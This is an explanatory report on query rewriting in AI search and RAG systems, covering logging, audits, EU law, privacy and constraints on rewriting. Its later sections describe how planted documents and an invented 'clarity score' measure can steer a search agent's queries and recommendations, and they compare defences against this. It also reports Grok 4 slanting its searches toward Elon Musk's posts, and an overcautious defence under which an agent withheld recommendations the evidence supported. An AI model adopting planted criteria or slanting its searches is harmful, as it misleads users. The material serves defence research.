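OpenAI says ChatGPT's Sources button opens the cited sources and other relevant links. The extra links may include a page that the answer didn't cite, but they don't show which query found it or what a different query would have found.

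In *Requesting OpenAI insight into search*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked how to see the exact queries ChatGPT sends to search engines and the responses that come back. The user worried that someone who looks up a medical question for a relative might get results based on ChatGPT's saved memories of the searcher, especially if they just ask for "a good cure for a cold" without mentioning the relative.

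Many people use AI search through another company's app, whose developer decides what to show them. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to show citations as "prominent, clickable links", but that rule doesn't cover queries. Google makes queries easier to show. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* describes a list of queries, each with a link to its search, which developers can build into their own display. A user who clicks a link can at least see other results for the same words.

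Microsoft logs every web query that Copilot sends and can link it to the prompt and the response. It tells users that their IT administrators can view this information, so an employee using the chat pane might be unable to see a query that the IT department can look up.

Showing queries on screen helped people catch Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's posts. But most people won't read the queries for an ordinary question, and a mildly slanted query such as "marrowleaf benefits for sleep" might not bother those who do. Someone has to collect many queries to find a pattern.

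### A common format for logs

Companies often build a RAG system from several suppliers' products, each of which records its operations in its own way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for these records. The basic unit is the span, which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a search.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for retrieval. The span has one field for "the query text used for retrieval" and another for the retrieved documents, each of which should have an identifier and a score. It has no separate field for the user's original question.

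Read literally, OpenTelemetry's description of the query field means that it should contain the rewritten query. But of the two examples given, "What is the capital of France?" looks like something a person would ask, while "weather in Paris" looks like something a rewriter would produce. If a company records the user's question in this field by mistake, nobody reading the log could tell that the query had been rewritten.

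A developer can still keep both the original question and the rewritten query. When a language model does the rewriting, the call to that model gets its own span, with fields for the instructions, the messages the model received and the text it wrote. The messages would include the original question, and the rewritten query would appear as the output in that span and again in the retrieval span that follows.

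The developer has to switch on all of these text fields, though, because OpenTelemetry advises against recording them by default. Its reasons are storage costs, legal requirements and the need to control who can read user data. For products already in use, it suggests storing the text separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span.

These details come from the April 2026 version, which OpenTelemetry labelled as in development. The generative AI conventions have since moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, and OpenTelemetry lists both retrieval fields among those that moved. A company that adopts the format should record which version it uses.

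### What a useful log entry contains

A log entry should let an investigator repeat the search and see what input the rewriter received. The entry below uses the invented supplement marrowleaf and the five documents from the first example. The retriever again counts matching words and returns two documents.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Original question | "Is marrowleaf safe for daily use?" |
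| Earlier conversation used | None |
| Saved memory used | "User has trouble sleeping" (saved 3 November 2026) |
| Rewriter | Example-rewriter, version 3.2 |
| Rewriter's prompt | Version 17 |
| Retriever and collection | Word-counting retriever, version 1; collection of 3 December 2026 |
| Rewritten query 1 | "marrowleaf benefits for sleep and stress" |
| Results for query 1 | Rank 1: document C (score 4). Rank 2: document D (score 3) |
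| Rewritten query 2 | "marrowleaf sleep trial" |
| Results for query 2 | Rank 1: document D (score 3). Rank 2: document C (score 2) |
| Documents given to the generator | C and D |

Suppose the user was asking for his father, who has liver disease. The answer reported better sleep and no known harm, and the father became ill. An investigator can see from this entry that both queries were about sleep and that neither returned document B, which contains a warning that marrowleaf is not safe for people with liver disease. The saved memory is an obvious possible cause, and the investigator can run the rewriter again without it to test this.

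The final answer and its citations alone would give the investigator two genuine documents but no explanation of why the system chose them. A log of only the queries would be better, but someone reading it might reasonably conclude that the user had asked about sleep.

The version numbers are useful only if the company also keeps the old versions. If an engineer overwrites prompt 17 with prompt 18, nobody can use the number in the log to look up what prompt 17 said. A model's name can also be too vague, because a supplier may replace the model behind it. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a developer requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4-0613".

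The log entry lists the retrieved documents separately from those the generator received because systems can drop documents between retrieval and generation. Azure, for instance, can omit a document that exceeds the response's size limit, and its record includes a warning if the omitted document was the most relevant one. Without both lists, an auditor might blame the query for missing a document that the search found.

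A search agent's log needs an entry for every search, in order, with the documents the agent had read before writing each query. Otherwise, the "clarity score" query from the poisoning example would look like a sensible query the agent came up with itself. For web searches, the company should also keep a copy or a digital fingerprint of each page, because the same address may later show different text.

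### Comparing the two searches

A counterfactual audit compares the documents a system finds with and without the rewrite. The auditor searches once with the original question and once with the rewritten query, keeping the retriever, the collection and the number of results the same. Because no model has to write an answer, an operator can do this for thousands of questions with little computation.

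A common way to compare two sets of documents is the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = (number of documents in both A and B) / (number of different documents in A and B together)

If two top-five lists share two documents, they contain 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 different documents, so the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The table gives the other possible values for two lists of five.

| Documents shared | Different documents in total | Jaccard overlap |
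|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The measure gives only 0.43 to two five-document lists that share three documents. It also ignores order, so an audit should compare the ranks too.

The two lists need to be about the same length. If a system sends out several queries and collects 20 documents, including all five that the original question would have found, the overlap is 5/20, or 0.25. The two lists above have the same score, although this rewrite lost none of the original documents. When the lengths differ, a better measure is the share of the original documents that the system kept, which here is 100%.

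A low overlap between the results for the original and rewritten queries does not prove that the rewrite did harm. When a rewriter replaces "it" with "Yoga" in a follow-up question, the search should find different and much better pages, so an overlap near zero would be a good sign. Two result lists can also have no pages in common but contain the same news agency story from different websites.

A high overlap also does not prove that a rewrite is safe. Two five-document lists that share four documents score 0.67, but the document the rewrite dropped could be the only one with a warning.

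Overlap is therefore most useful for choosing which cases to read. Before deciding what counts as low overlap, the auditor should measure how much the results change after a harmless paraphrase, or when the same agent runs twice, as Pagadala and colleagues did.

The auditor then has to look at what the documents contain, not just count the warnings. In the marrowleaf example, a count would make the side-effects rewrite look best, even though that search loses the document with the general answer. Finally, the auditor can give each set of documents to the same generator and check whether the answer changes.

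Operators can see, log and audit the rewriting step on their own systems, but outsiders often can't. A Copilot user could paste the displayed query into Bing, though Bing may not return exactly what it gave Copilot. Microsoft tells Azure customers that they can rerun logged queries, but that it can't guarantee a precise reconstruction, partly because public web data changes and some sources depend on the user's identity. OpenAI lets developers restrict searches to cached or indexed pages, which might make repeated tests easier to compare.

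Search agents are harder to audit because only the first query has a clear counterpart in the user's question. For a later query, the auditor could restore everything the agent had read up to that point, replace the query with a more neutral one and let the agent continue. The auditor would need to run each version several times, because agents often take different paths even from the same starting point.

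### Changing one feature of the question

A counterfactual audit can show that a rewrite changed the results, but not why the rewriter wrote it. Paired tests help find the cause. The auditor asks two questions that differ in one feature, such as a brand, a language or a person's gender, and compares the resulting queries. Willison's rewording of his question to Grok 4 was a paired test.

To test whether a rewriter adopts the user's opinion, an auditor could take 100 supplements and ask about each one twice. One version begins "I've heard good things about this" and the other "I've heard bad things about this", and both then ask whether the supplement is safe. For each version, the auditor records whether any of the system's queries mentions a risk.

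Suppose both versions lead to the same result for 76 supplements, only the negative version produces a query about risks for 18, and only the positive version does for six. If the opinion made no difference, each of these last 24 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The opinion therefore probably affects the queries.

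The auditor does not need to know the ideal query for any of these questions, which is a big advantage because two experts may well write different searches for the same question. But the test works only if everything else stays the same. The auditor should turn off memory, start a new conversation for each question, fix the location and run the two versions at about the same time.

A real difference between rewrites can be harmless. Two drugs can have different known risks, so a good rewriter may search for liver damage with one and heart problems with the other. Differences caused by how a user words an opinion are easier to judge, because the facts about a supplement don't depend on what the user has heard. Some difference would still be reasonable, since a user who mentions bad reports may want the system to look into them. It would be more worrying if the system stopped looking for risks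 when the user mentioned good reports.

Paired tests can also miss a backdoor that affects only one product, so an auditor should test names and topics that someone has a reason to manipulate.

### What European law requires

Neither of the two most relevant EU laws mentions query rewriting, but both can apply to systems that use it.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Companies that supply or use the system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research facts and the law, with some exceptions for minor or preparatory tasks.

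A RAG system that finds case law for a judge could therefore fall under these rules, while a general chatbot that answers a question about a supplement normally would not. The Act does not say that the court's system must log its rewritten queries. But the system would be hard to monitor properly without them, so a regulator could reasonably expect the log to include them.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires the log to include the database searched and the input that led to a match. It has no similar list for text searches.

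The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses mentioned above. Companies should check which date applies before treating these duties as binding.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The Act's definition of a recommender system includes systems that order users' search results. A large shopping site's rewriter might count as a main parameter if it strongly affects which products appear. A general explanation would be enough, so the site would not have to show shoppers their rewritten queries.

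The DSA has stronger rules for very large search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess the risks that their algorithms create for society, pay for an independent audit every year and explain how their systems work if regulators ask. Google Search and Bing are designated as very large search engines. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly EU users, well above the threshold.

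Regulators could use these powers to ask how Google's query fan-out works or to request samples of its queries. Researchers with official approval can also request data from very large platforms and search engines to study such risks. The DSA gives ordinary users no similar right to see the query behind a particular answer, and these rules do not cover a company's internal document search.

### Privacy costs and blind spots

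A good log contains sensitive information. The sample entry above includes a health question and a note about the user's sleep, and with the user's name attached it would become part of a medical history. OpenTelemetry warns that the query field may contain sensitive information and that the message fields are likely to.

Rewritten queries also go to search providers, sometimes with details from saved memories. OpenAI says the queries it sends to Bing for business and university accounts don't include account numbers, device identifiers or IP addresses. This makes a query harder to trace to a person, but the query itself can still contain a name or a rare disease.

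Showing the rewritten query to the person who asked poses much less privacy risk than storing it for an auditor, because the company doesn't have to keep it any longer than it otherwise would. For audits, the company could keep full log entries for a small random sample of questions, delete them after a fixed time and let only a few people read them. But a small sample will probably miss a problem that affects one product or a few users, as a deliberate manipulation would. Storing every entry would make such a problem easier to find but a leak much more damaging.

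Even a complete log doesn't prove why a model wrote a query. In the sample entry, "sleep" probably came from the saved memory, but the rewriter might also have learned in training to link marrowleaf with sleep. Running the rewriter again without the memory would help to distinguish between these explanations. Some systems also return a summary of the model's reasoning, as Google's example does, which can suggest what to test but doesn't prove the cause.

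Finally, a search can change without any change in its text. A dense retriever compares vectors, which nobody can read as sentences. If somebody trained the retriever to place questions about marrowleaf's safety close to documents praising it, the search would favour those documents even if the logged query matched the user's question word for word. Comparing the two texts would not reveal the change.

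HyDE also searches with a vector, but the pseudo-documents behind it are text, so a company can log every one. An auditor has to judge changes inside the retriever by their results. For example, the auditor can send the same query to a second, independent retriever, such as BM25, and read the documents that only one of them found. Two retrievers will often return different documents even without tampering, so a difference is a reason to look more closely but not proof of tampering.

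## How can rewriting be constrained, and at what cost?

Logs help an operator find a bad rewrite after it happens. Constraints can prevent one or limit the damage, but most make the system slower or more likely to miss documents that a freer rewrite would have found.

### Asking for minimal rewrites

The simplest constraint is a sentence or two in the rewriter's prompt. For the conversations in their poisoning benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues instructed the model to avoid unnecessary rephrasing, add no terms or concepts new to the conversation, and stay "as close as possible to the shape and meaning" of the user's last message. If the message already made sense alone, the model was to return it unchanged. The benchmark doesn't include a comparison with a looser prompt, so it doesn't show how much these restrictions helped. The prompt also allows the model to use any word from earlier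 in the chat, including a mistaken one.

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) compared prompts on 648 finance questions. Ministral 8B, a small open model, rewrote each question, and a dense retriever searched with only the rewrite. The table shows how often the ranking score fell.

| Instruction to the rewriter | Questions with worse results |
|---|---|
| Minimal: keep all technical terms and add no new constraints | 23.6% |
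| Standard: keep the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context | 35.3% |
| Aggressive: expand and clarify freely | 42.4% |

The minimal rewriting prompt did a third less harm than the standard prompt, but it still made results worse for almost one question in four. These figures count only losses, so they don't show how many improvements the minimal prompt also prevented.

The model often failed to preserve the user's intent, even though the standard prompt included an instruction to do so. For example, it rewrote "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a US retirement account) as "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" The relevant document used only the word "transfer" and dropped out of the top ten. The meaning changed too, because a rollover usually means moving money from another retirement account. When someone asked how "taking over payments" works in personal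 finance, the model added "in e-commerce platforms".

Across four versions of the retriever, the standard prompt lowered the average score on the finance questions by 9.0%. On a collection of COVID-19 papers it raised the score by 5.1%, though that test had only 50 questions. In one of those questions, the rewriter changed "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", the name most of the papers use, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87. An instruction to keep all technical terms might well have prevented this improvement.

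Too little rewriting can also hurt retrieval. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which is about checking claims made in conversation, cites an experiment in which rewording formal claims as casual speech cut document recall from 90% to 72%. Making the language more formal can help, but if the rewriter guesses wrong about who "he" is, it changes the claim. The damage is greater if the system checks the rewritten claim instead of the original, which is a good reason to give the generator the user's own words.

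### Checking that the meaning survives

A fidelity check compares the rewritten query with the user's question before the search runs. A simple version lists the names, numbers, dates and negations in the question and looks for each one in the rewrite. If something is missing, the rewriter tries again, and if that fails too, the system searches with the original question.

Suppose someone asks, "Which marrowleaf trials since 2023 did Sunpetal not pay for?" and the rewriter produces "marrowleaf trials funded by Sunpetal". The rewrite keeps both names but drops the date and the "not", so the search looks for the trials the user wanted to exclude. The check would catch this, but it can't make the retriever apply the "not" in the corrected query. A retriever that matches words would still favour documents containing "Sunpetal", so the system would also need a way to exclude them.

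*SatIR* (2026), a system for matching patients with clinical trials, uses more thorough checks when it rewrites the trials' entry requirements. After each stage, it checks that no requirement has turned into its opposite, that no medically important content is missing, and that the logic is intact. If a check fails, the system tries again with feedback about the mistake. If retrying doesn't fix the problem, it keeps a less processed version of the text.

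SatIR does this while preparing its data, but a chatbot would have to do it while the user waits. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), a rewriter restates reasoning problems in several languages before a model solves them. The rewriting alone took a median of 4.2 seconds per problem, and more than 8.3 seconds for one problem in twenty. A short search query should take less time, but each failed check would mean another attempt.

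A strict check would also reject good rewrites. If every name had to stay exactly the same, the system could not replace "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", or "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". A looser check that accepts synonyms might also accept "rollover" for "transfer".

Checking for missing words doesn't catch harmful additions either. In another of Kotte's examples, "Tax: 1099 paper form" became "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions", which keeps the number but narrows the search to one type of 1099 form. Similarly, "marrowleaf benefits for sleep and stress" keeps the only name in the user's question, but the user had asked about safety.

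The system could require every word it adds to have some basis in the conversation or the user's history, but a word can meet that requirement and still lead to the wrong results. *WeFair* (2026), which studies short-video search, gives the example of someone who types "crepe cake". Their recent activity suggests they want videos of people eating, but their older history includes recipe tutorials. Adding "how to make" would have some basis in that history but return the wrong kind of video. Leaving the query unchanged would avoid that mistake but wouldn't find the eating videos.

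SatIR works on trial requirements and *Rewrite What Matters* works on reasoning problems, so neither shows how much a fidelity check would improve ordinary RAG searches, where it is still a proposal.

### Rewriting only when needed

Another option is to leave most queries unchanged. Kotte tried to predict which rewrites would do harm, using the change in length, the share of new words and the overlap between the query and the relevant documents. A real system could not measure that overlap because it would not know which documents were relevant. Even with this information, the predictor scored only 0.593, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

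Using the predictor to choose between the question and the rewrite was not reliably better than never rewriting. The cruder rule of rewriting only for the COVID-19 collection had a higher average score, but Kotte could pick that collection only after seeing the results.

Shanian, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Better Together*, had more success with a different method. Their system first searches with the user's question, and a reranker scores the results. If the best score is below 0.65, the system also searches with a Query2Doc rewrite and merges the two sets of results.

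The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten results. The company collection contains about 512,000 documents from a simulated business.

| Collection | User's question only | Rewrite when the score is low | Always search with both | Questions rewritten under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents | 39.2 | 43.6 | 47.9 | 39% |
| HotpotQA | 97.1 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 1.2% |
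| AmbigNQ | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 7.2% |

On the company documents, the rule achieved half the possible gain with 39% of the rewriting calls. Shanian and colleagues ran the 470 company questions three times each, and the rule made the result worse in only one of 1,410 cases. The rule is probably safer than Kotte's predictor because it adds to the original results instead of replacing them, and because it depends on what the search found rather than on the wording of the query.

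The answers improved less. On 200 of the company questions, the F1 score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 28.2 to 30.1 out of 100. Always searching with both raised it to 30.7. These results come from a simulation, and the researchers chose the threshold using scores from questions whose outcomes they already knew. They report that the threshold also worked on questions they had set aside.

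One of their control tests suggests an alternative that needs no rewriting. When the system searched only with the user's question but reranked 100 candidates instead of 20, it found a relevant company document for 44.3% of the questions, slightly more than with the rule. The reranker has to process five times as many documents, but this approach seems worth trying first because it can't change what the user asked.

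Rewriting made the test runs on the two web collections 9 to 18 times longer. Query2Doc added about 1.5 seconds per question. On the company documents, the rest of the process took so long that rewriting made little difference to the total time.

A model can also decide when to rewrite. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared a system that always used HyDE with an agent that chose whether and how to rewrite, and reports that the agent worked better. A company may also want to check whether it needs a rewriter at all, since *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting tends to help weaker retrievers and hurt stronger ones.

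A rule based on retrieval scores doesn't defend against poisoning, though. A document planted to match the user's question would probably score highly, so the system wouldn't search again.

### Letting the user edit the query

A product could show users the rewritten query and let them edit it before the search runs. This would delay every answer, and few people would want to approve dozens of queries from a research agent. The product could instead answer immediately and offer a button to search again with the user's own words.

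Editing works best for obvious mistakes, such as the wrong person or year, because a mild slant is easy to miss. People can also put their own slant back in. Participants in Leung and Urminsky's experiment slanted the searches they wrote themselves.

The experiments by Kotte and by Shanian and colleagues involved no users, so they can't show whether people would edit queries or whether the results would improve if they did. A company could test both by offering the button to some of its users and comparing the answers they get with those other users get.

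### Keeping the original question in the search

A system can always search with the user's question as well as the rewrites, but it then has to combine the results. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document points for its rank in each list and adds them up:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d), summed over each list that contains d

Suppose the system searches with the original question and three rewrites. Document A ranks first in the results for the original question but doesn't appear in the results for any rewrite. Document B ranks fifth for all three rewrites but doesn't appear in the results for the original question.

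| | Score with equal weights | Score if the original list counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 1/61 = **0.0164** | 3/61 = **0.0492** |
| Document B | 3/65 = **0.0462** | 3/65 = **0.0462** |

With equal weights, document B easily beats document A. It would still win, with a score of 0.0165, if it ranked 61st in just two of the rewritten lists. Including the original question therefore gives little protection unless its list gets extra weight. Counting that list three times gives it as much influence as the three rewrites together.

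A system could also reserve some of the generator's document slots, such as two out of five, for the top results from searching with the original question.

Both methods waste space when the user's wording doesn't work as a search. For example, results for "Does it help in reducing stress?" aren't worth reserving places for, because "it" is unclear outside the conversation. In a conversation, the protected query should be a minimal rewrite, such as one that replaces "it" with "Yoga".

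Extra weight also makes sense because the rewrites are not independent. Shanian and colleagues rewrote each AmbigNQ question in three ways: by asking related questions, using synonyms and making comparisons. The resulting lists were almost identical, with Jaccard overlaps of about 0.99. If one model writes three queries with the same slant, reciprocal rank fusion counts them as three separate votes.

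Their main merging method avoids this by keeping each document's best score from any search. On the company documents, combining the original question with four kinds of rewriting found a relevant document for 53.0% of questions, compared with 39.2% for the original question alone. On AmbigNQ, the same combination scored 93.0%, below both the original question (93.7%) and the best single rewriting method (95.5%). Reciprocal rank fusion also failed on AmbigNQ.

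Shanian and colleagues blame irrelevant documents that several searches returned. That explanation fits reciprocal rank fusion better than their own method, which gives no bonus to documents found by more than one search. They didn't test giving the original question extra weight or reserving places for its results, so their study doesn't show how much protection either would give or how many useful documents it would push out.

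### Reminding an agent of the question

Pan and colleagues designed root query anchoring to limit how far a search agent drifts from the user's question as it reads. The system saves the question and puts it back into the prompt when the agent plans subtasks from the documents it has found, and again when it summarizes what it has learned and proposes further questions.

The test used ten questions, with five planted documents for each. The affected-claims measure is the weighted share of the report that matched the attacker's documents. The quality score compares the report with a reference report.

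| Defence | Affected claims | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.50 |
| Filtering out unnatural text | 29.3% | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing the queries | 24.6% | 0.49 |
| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| Root query anchoring | 18.3% | 0.62 |

Anchoring had the best result on both measures and needed no extra training. Part of the gain in quality may come from the scoring, which favors reports that stay close to the question. The new prompt also included instructions to cover different periods, places, causes and contrasts, so broader research could explain some of the improvement.

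The quality scores come from runs under attack, so they don't show whether anchoring makes an agent miss useful leads when nobody is attacking it. In tests of two other research agents on the same ten questions, anchoring cut the share of affected claims from 7.5% to 4.0% in one and from 15.9% to 6.6% in the other, but the results varied widely between questions.

Anchoring also leaves the planted documents in the collection. In the nuclear fusion example, about a third of the agent's subtasks were still poisoned, down from 77%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around the defence by using the same terms as the user's question.

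### Why an on-topic query can still adopt a planted criterion

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding, the attack that introduces a made-up measure for comparing products. One, which they describe as root query anchoring, works differently from the version above. It compares the vector of each new query with that of the original question and discards the query if the two are not similar enough. They set the similarity threshold so that 90% of the agent's follow-up queries would pass when there was no attack.

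The table covers two models, with 160 runs for each figure.

| Defence | Attacker's product ranked first, under attack | Best product ranked first, no attack | Tokens per run, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Detecting hidden commands | 20.0% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Discarding dissimilar queries | 20.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Telling the agent to verify sources | 8.8% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
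| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% | 10,500 |

Discarding queries that were dissimilar to the original question didn't help, because a planted criterion doesn't change a query's subject. "Which marrowleaf brand is best?" doesn't define "best", so a search for clarity scores still fits the question. A similarity score can show that both queries are about marrowleaf brands, but not that the seller made up clarity scores as the standard for judging them.

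Queries that named the invented measure were somewhat less similar to the original question than ordinary follow-ups (median similarity 0.42, compared with 0.60). But the two groups overlapped so much that the filter removed only 39% of the queries naming the measure, along with 9% of the ordinary ones. A stricter limit would have removed many more of the useful queries.

The agent also often found the attacker's pages about the measure in its first round of searches, before it had written any follow-up queries that could be filtered. Without any defence, this happened in 40% of runs on the fuller collection and 82% on a sparser one.

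Luo and colleagues did not test the reminder that Pan and colleagues added to the agent's prompt. The reminder might not help much against this attack, because an agent can reread the question about the best brand and still believe that clarity scores answer it.

The most effective defence was telling the agent to cross-check sources and distrust measures that only a few sources use. It cut the attack's success by more than half but made the agent less useful. Without an attack, the agent failed to name any top product in 12.5% of runs, although the evidence clearly favoured one. Under attack, it chose the best product in 66% of runs, down from 73% with no defence. So the instruction worked mainly by making the agent recommend fewer products, not better ones. That would annoy someone shopping for a vacuum cleaner, but it may be acceptable for a medical question, where a wrong answer can do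 serious harm.

Provenance tagging records where an idea came from. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one website has mentioned so far, the system labels the pages that search finds. A criterion that only labelled pages support must not decide the agent's conclusion, because a search for "clarity score" will find pages that mention clarity scores, and those pages are not independent evidence that the scores matter.

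The tags added almost no overhead and never stopped the agent from choosing the best product when there was no attack. But they appeared in only 21% of the attacked runs, because the agent had often found the measure in other ways. When the attacker mentioned the measure on a second website, the attack's success rate was 17.5% with tagging and 18.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule also matches only acronyms and capitalized phrases, so it would miss "clarity score" in lower case.

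Luo and colleagues suggest checking whether websites share a publisher, how their pages have changed, and when a concept first appeared, but they have not tested these checks.
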